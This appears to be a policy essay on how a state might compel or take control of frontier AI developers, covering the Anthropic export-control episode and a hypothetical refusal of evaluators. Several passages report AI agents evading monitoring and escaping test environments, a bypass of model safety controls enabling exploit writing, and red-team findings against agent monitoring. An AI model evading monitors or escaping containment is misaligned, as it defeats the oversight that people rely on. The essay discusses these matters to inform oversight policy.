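The pressure did not get the department the clause it wanted. Nine months after the deadline, Michael was still complaining on CNBC that Anthropic would not allow the uses he needed. The company had gone public the day before, valued at almost $2 trillion. The department had excluded a supplier whose models it had found useful enough to use in operations during the Iran war, after the talks had collapsed.

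Anthropic had refused a customer's terms. No arbitrator, regulator or standards body had ruled against it and no law required it to sign, so a step-in power over firms that defy binding decisions would not have applied. It had not turned away evaluators either. The department and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic's role was to answer their questions.

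The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still matter to a developer that did turn evaluators away. If a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, officials could argue that an untested model is also a risk and exclude its maker from defence contracts. The developer would lose some sales, but the exclusion would not give evaluators access to the model.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut down two models

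On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department often sends such letters to firms selling chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to either model.

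If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, American export rules may treat that as an export to the foreigner's home country. The letter therefore covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees there.

Anthropic said that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so an order aimed at some of its customers led it to disable both models for everyone in the world, including Americans. Aldermere would face the same problem if a minister ordered it to stop supplying foreign nationals that same night. It has one network of pipes and no record of its customers' nationalities, so it could be sure of obeying only by closing the main valve.

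The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safety controls. The method reportedly let the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Just Security's commentary called on Commerce to explain the threat and the steps that would remove it, and warned that without broader safety rules the department might be left with only private, one-off orders.

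Commerce eased the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which let "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could supply the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On the same day, another developer said it had shown the government what its new models could do before launch and was releasing them to a small group first at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the order against Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days.

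### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation covering exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the letter poorly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation applies to a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

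Both have a larger problem. Under the rules, a company "releases" technology to a foreigner when it reveals the technology itself, such as source code. A person using Fable 5 gets answers to questions but does not see the model weights or the code. Commerce had also previously taken the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export, in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that Mayer Brown cites. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to let Commerce control that kind of access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power.

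The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it starts to look like transferring it. But in a similar case, the export rules do not count sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

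Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which an answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. That might justify blocking particular answers, such as some about weapons, but it would not easily justify blocking two whole models, and the letter did not mention individual answers.

The critics have the better legal argument, but the government's position is stronger on the facts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

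The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The withdrawal probably left the judge with nothing to decide, much as the Army's departure ended the Montgomery Ward case in 1945.

Anthropic obeyed at once, and its own staff turned the models off, so the episode doesn't show what Commerce would have done about a refusal. An order to stop is also the easiest kind for a developer to carry out. Making a company open its systems to evaluators for several weeks would need far more cooperation.

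### Safeguards the two actions lacked

Most step-in laws give firms at least some of the protections in the table, but Anthropic had few of them in either federal action.

| Safeguard | Supply-chain designations | Export-control letter | Example from a step-in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Announced on social media; Anthropic first saw the memo with the reasons during its lawsuit | The government did not publish the letter; Bloomberg did, four days later | Brazil's decree must state the aims and limits of the intervention |
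| Notice | Three days to accept the clause, but no warning of the sabotage claim | None | English water companies get at least 21 days to object to a proposed final order |
| Hearing | None beforehand; 30 days to appeal to the department afterwards | None beforehand | In England, the High Court hears the case before it removes the managers |
| End date | None | None announced; Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | One year for an EU bank's temporary administrator, with exceptional renewals |

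Some step-in laws also let the state act without warning, but an American national bank that defies an order has already had a hearing on it. Anthropic had no earlier hearing because there was no earlier order.

Urgency could excuse some of this in June, since a method for misusing a hacking tool can spread in hours, but Commerce could still have sent Anthropic its evidence the next day and set a date for a reply. Urgency is a poor excuse in the first case, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. That is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company might sabotage a military operation at any moment.

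The courts settled some of the questions that a statute would have settled in advance, but slowly. Lin took 17 days to grant temporary relief and 171 days to issue a judgment. The D.C. Circuit, which had refused to suspend the designation in April, took 200 days to rule. The FASCSA designation had no deadline like Brazil's 180 days, and it stayed in force throughout.

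## What taking control of an AI developer would involve

When the Commerce Department restricted two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic's own engineers turned them off. If the engineers had refused, an official sent to do it would have had to find out which computers the models ran on, who owned those computers and whose passwords worked. Aldermere's new manager can see most of what he controls by walking round the waterworks. A frontier developer's valuable assets are files, accounts and people, and many of the files are on computers that belong to other companies.

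### What a controller would need

The model weights matter most, because anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers. The developer keeps the main copy, and cloud companies that rent it computers may hold others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers protect their weights and training systems against insiders as well as outside attackers. A court hearing a case could also forbid a particular firm to delete, move or copy the files and require it to list every copy.

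If a model's weights leak, no order can bring them back. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread around the world within hours. A single copy could take much less time. A model with one trillion weights of two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which a connection carrying 10 billion bits a second would transfer in about 27 minutes. An official should therefore leave the weights where they are and limit who can open them, because sending them to a government building would create another copy to guard.

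*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that developers may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. But a government can lend a company security experts without taking it over.

Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, often under contracts worth billions of dollars. A controller would have to take over those contracts and keep paying. Congress would also have to stop cloud companies from ending their contracts when an official took charge, as banking law does with most of a bank's suppliers. Otherwise, the cloud companies could cut off the models that customers already use.

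A cloud company could also help the state, since it can shut down the computers that run a model even if it doesn't understand the model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. A cloud shutdown would not work against a developer that moved the model to its own data centre or to a country where the order had no force.

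The weights are also useless without the code that runs them and the credentials that give access to both. Individual engineers and security staff hold the passwords, digital keys and administrator accounts. A court could order the firm to give the official an administrator account, and a statute could make employees help, as the British steel Act does. If the old managers kept their accounts, they could undo his changes remotely, much as Sewell Avery went on running most of Montgomery Ward by telephone. But if the official cancelled every old account immediately, he might unknowingly stop systems that depended on them.

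Some of the accounts with permissions belong to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, which developers use to write code and run experiments. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that outside evaluators check what these agents may do and whether they can get around the limits, because agents have already evaded monitoring and escaped from closed test environments. A controller who changed only the staff's passwords would leave the agents' accounts unsecured.

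The firm runs the safety systems, which include filters that block dangerous answers, software that watches the agents, and people who read its alerts. The state could order that no one, including its own official, switch them off or weaken them. If they lapsed, customers might get dangerous help and the firm's agents would work unwatched. These systems have flaws even when their builders are in charge. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

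Staff are the one thing on the list that nobody can secure. The state can offer researchers pay and protection from lawsuits, but it cannot make them stay, and in California a non-compete clause cannot keep them from joining a rival. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is known to its staff but not written down. If they left, the company would fall behind its rivals over some months. It would be in danger much sooner if the people who understood the monitoring alerts were among the first to go.

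### A developer that turns evaluators away

Wexcombe, an invented American developer, has a chatbot with 40 million users and a stronger model that it has not released. Its engineers already use the new model to write code. Under a law that Congress has not passed, a regulator orders the company to let six evaluators test the new model for three weeks. Wexcombe appeals and loses, so the order is final. The board still refuses, saying that the evaluators would pass the company's secrets to competitors.

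This differs from a refusal to supply a service. If Aldermere stopped pumping, people would need water the same day, and the state would have to run the works. But suppose Aldermere had built a second reservoir, had not yet connected it, and would not let inspectors test the water. The state would need a sample and a valve kept shut until the laboratory reported, but it would have no reason to take over the pumps, the billing or the old reservoir. Similarly, at Wexcombe the state needs information about one model and a pause while it gets that information.

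The comparison is imperfect, because an unreleased model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test. A pause that covered only release would not prevent such harm, just as shutting the valve to the town would not protect Aldermere's own staff if they kept drinking from the new reservoir.

| Response | Speed | Skill the state needs | Harm to users | Added risk of leaked weights | Does the state get its information? |
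|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Starts at once, but may never work | Little | None | None | Only if the board gives in |
| Court-ordered halt to release | Days or weeks | Little | None, since no customer has the model | None | Only if the board gives in |
| Compulsory access, with the firm still running | Days to get in, then three weeks of testing | A few expert evaluators | Little | Some | Yes, unless staff obstruct the evaluators |
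| Full operation by the state | A day to take legal control, much longer to understand the systems | Evaluators, and people to run everything else | Possible failures in the chatbot that 40 million people use | Highest | Yes, through the same evaluators |

Suppose Wexcombe expects the new model to earn a profit of $12 million a day and the fine is $5 million a day. If it obeys, it waits three weeks and sells the model for the other 344 days of the year, earning about $4.13 billion. If it refuses, releases the model anyway and pays the fine every day, it earns about $2.56 billion. Obeying earns more if the evaluators find nothing serious. But suppose the board thinks there is a chance q that they will find something that keeps the model off the market all year. The expected profit from obeying is then (1 − q) × $4.13 billion, which is less than the profit from refusing once q passes about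 38%. So the fine would only deter companies that expect to pass the evaluation.

A halt stops sales of Wexcombe's new model, so refusing would earn the company nothing and still cost it $5 million a day. Enforcing a halt also takes little expertise, because a judge can easily find out whether a product is on sale. The harm is much smaller than in June, when a model that people were already using disappeared, because nobody has yet built a business on the new one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that an administrative order can withdraw a model already in use without notice, and that customers usually have no remedy under their contracts.

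But if using the model internally saved the company more than $5 million a day, a board that expected a bad result would still rather refuse. The halt therefore has to cover internal use, which a judge cannot check by looking at what the company offers the public. Computer logs from the company and its cloud supplier would be the best evidence. At least one developer accepts that the law could limit internal use. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Dario Amodei has suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

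A halt also gives the state no information about the model. Only the two forms of entry provide any, and both depend on the same few evaluators, so running all of Wexcombe would not improve the testing. It would mean keeping a chatbot working for 40 million people and giving new officials access to the weights just as unhappy employees were leaving with what they knew.

### Letting evaluators in by force

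Developers have begun to let evaluators in voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, have started at Anthropic, and he wants a law to require them. The visits so far have been small. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report that the visitors could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

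OpenAI had agreed to that visit. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have still not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. A company that had fought the order in court would hold back more. It could give the evaluators a weaker version of the model, lose their passwords, or assign them an uninformed guide.

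An order can deal with some of this in advance. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and that developers give reasons when they deny a request. A judge could rule on those reasons within a day or two. The company could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If Wexcombe later released a model with a different fingerprint, the regulator would know that the evaluators had tested a different one. The fingerprint would not show whether the evaluators had received the right file, so they would also need the training records.

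The board's fear about secrets has some basis. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on know-how. It suggests supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Wexcombe could reasonably ask for all of these safeguards, but needing them does not justify refusing entry once a court has upheld the order. An order can also protect trade secrets by listing who may see the findings.

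If Wexcombe's managers still kept the evaluators out, a judge could fine or jail them for contempt. The next resort would be a narrow step-in, in which the judge would appoint an official to do only what the company had refused to do, a remedy called substituted performance. The official would control the accounts needed to open one test environment, and the board would keep running everything else. The official would need help from at least one engineer who knew the system. If nobody helped, the official could have the cloud company keep the model switched off, so the state would get its pause but not the information it wanted. That would be tolerable for some time, because no customer depends on the model.

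The official might get more help from staff than the board expects. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. These employees would have little reason to obstruct an evaluation, but they might resign if the official told them to remove a model's safeguards.

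Narrow access would not be enough if Wexcombe's managers were sending the weights abroad, if the model were already acting outside the company's control, or if the company collapsed and stopped paying its security staff. Someone would then have to take charge of the computers at once, which an official with powers over only a single test environment could not do. The refusal alone does not prove that such an emergency exists.

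### Should the state run AI companies at all?

Most of the debate about nationalising AI companies has little to do with refused evaluations. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors decide the companies can never make enough money. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, and the data centres would operate like a public water or power utility. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. They would not rescue executives or investors, and they would bring pay into line with the civil service.

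Their condition, a crash, was far from met in December 2026, when investors had just valued Anthropic very highly. A crash would make their plan more workable, though, because researchers on civil-service pay would have fewer places to go than during a boom. Others would not wait for a crash. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, an argument that would apply even to a developer that had passed every evaluation.

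Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and the milder kind, where the government takes shares or a cut of the profits. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rely on broad taxes and general regulation instead.

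*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), from the Cato Institute, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies and to President Trump's interest in a federal stake. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that seizing stock without payment would probably violate the Constitution, and that a regulator might go easy on a company whose share price mattered to the Treasury. They also worry that the government could influence what a chatbot may say and obtain its users' data.

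The objections about shares and favouritism don't apply to an official who owns nothing and leaves after three weeks, but those about speech and data do, because anyone with an administrator account might be able to read users' conversations or change the model's answers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, tries to meet the same worries by keeping public stakes small and passive, in a separate fund with few or no votes. A passive shareholder could not make Wexcombe let the evaluators in. Kalash also suggests that companies supported by public money place safety documents or essential model infrastructure in escrow with a neutral third party. That would be more useful after a refusal, because the evaluators would have material to examine.

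The blogger jhallard thinks that force would defeat its own purpose. He imagines the government pressing a lab for an existing model, then for the newest one, then for a version without its refusals. Engineers stop working late, a few senior researchers resign, investors lose confidence, and the government has to guarantee the company's debts in return for seats on the board. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders. He offers this as a thought experiment and does not discuss the law. His best evidence is Meta, which hired leading researchers at very high pay and still had not caught up when he wrote.

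The argument is strong against a government that wants the best models for itself, but weaker against one that wants a pause. A company that develops its next model more slowly is still safe to inspect, and the evaluators need to understand only the current model. The argument does make a threatened takeover less credible, because a government that fears losing its lead over China will hesitate to disrupt a leading lab, and the lab's board will know that. The board has less reason to doubt that the state would send in six evaluators, since that would disrupt the lab less.

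He also expects the labs' protection to weaken. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much easier, since governments have long experience of pressuring executives. If he is right, a takeover that would fail today could work in a few years.

The state can also gain control without a takeover. The Cairo Review describes "soft nationalization", in which developers stay in private hands while the government gradually obtains reports, early access to models, a say over releases and priority in a crisis. According to the Review, this process is already under way in the United States, and a direct seizure is unlikely without a crisis, partly because the labs are so closely tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and other businesses. It suggests that Washington could go further if officials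 were unable to evaluate a training run independently, which is the situation Wexcombe's refusal would create.

One argument for writing the rules early is that informal pressure leaves a developer with no order to challenge. But governments may prefer to have no law, because a narrow one would give them less power than they might get informally.

### One government with the strongest systems

The most serious objection to wider control is that the government could misuse it. The Department of War failed to make Anthropic lift its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A controller appointed by the same government, with all the board's powers, could lift them. He might even order the staff to retrain the model so that it no longer refused. If officials did this at two or three leading companies, one government would control most of the strongest systems, and nobody outside it could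 easily check how it used them.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a government project would be a good idea, but she lists what it would need to be safe. This includes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models, pauses that staff as well as leaders could trigger, protected ways for employees to dissent, and plans for responding if people inside the project try to seize power. A government that had just taken over a company in a hurry would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

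Other countries would react too. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing comes to see American labs as parts of a national-security project, both governments will feel pressure to bring their labs closer to the state. Private control is also dangerous, because a handful of executives would hold the same systems with even less public oversight. The advantage of a narrow power is that the models stay with the developer and the state gains knowledge of them without taking possession.

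### The clauses a narrow law would need

Most of the clauses already exist in laws about banks, steelworks or computer networks. The table sets out what Congress could borrow.

| Clause | Precedent |
|---|---|
| The law covers only developers of the most capable models | California's SB 53, which puts its main duties on large frontier developers |
| The ground is wilful refusal of a final order to undergo evaluation | The American bank law on wilful violation of a final order |
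| The state need not also prove that the model is dangerous | The same law's ground for banks that refuse to show records to an examiner |
| A judge hears both sides first, or within days in an emergency | England's High Court hearing for water companies, and the fast procedures that the European Court of Human Rights suggested in *Capital Bank* |
| The model stays out of use until the evaluators finish | The EU AI Act's power to restrict a model, though no enacted law clearly reaches internal use |
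| The official may do only the acts that the order lists | Australia's power to carry out specified acts on a firm's computers |
| The power ends on a fixed date | Australia's 20-day limit on each authorisation |
| Nobody may use, copy, retrain or sell the model for the state's benefit | California's ban on a PG&E receiver selling the business, and the old guarantee of secrecy for pesticide data |
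| Cloud companies must keep supplying the developer, and get paid | The American bank law on suppliers' contracts |
| Nobody may sue employees for helping | The British steel Act |
| The firm pays for the access, and the state pays for damage it causes | The British steel Act on costs, and Justice Reed's opinion in *Pewee Coal* |
| Someone independent of the official reports on whether the evaluation took place | The Inspector-General who oversees Australia's cyber agency |

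The time limit would need to be longer than Australia's, which would expire the day before a three-week evaluation ended. Thirty days, with one extension that only a judge could grant, would allow for a slow start and still keep the official's control temporary.

Pausing internal use has the weakest precedent. Even the FRONTIER Act would allow it only for a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A law that paused internal use merely because the evaluators had not finished would go further, and a court might ask why the company should lose the use of a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. The best answer is that the company could end the pause by giving the evaluators access. But the company could not end it that way if the evaluators were late, so the pause should end if the state causes the delay.

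The ban on using the model for the state's benefit would be the hardest to enforce, because the government would be policing itself. The limits in the precedents bind a receiver supervised by a court and an agency that could owe compensation. Congress could add criminal penalties for officials who break the ban and let the developer sue, but the developer might never learn that someone had copied its weights. This is another reason to keep the files on the developer's own systems, where its staff can see who opens them.

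Critics on both sides will object to the limit on who is covered. Ya Libnan's reprint quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calling Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. An inspection power does little about a model that is already on thousands of private computers, so there is good reason for the narrow law to begin with the largest developers.

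None of the clauses would provide the state with evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would examine models before release. Developers could release their models if the centre missed a deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. The paper puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. At six evaluators each, the state would need about 30 people to be ready to enter all of them at once, far fewer than it would need to run Wexcombe.
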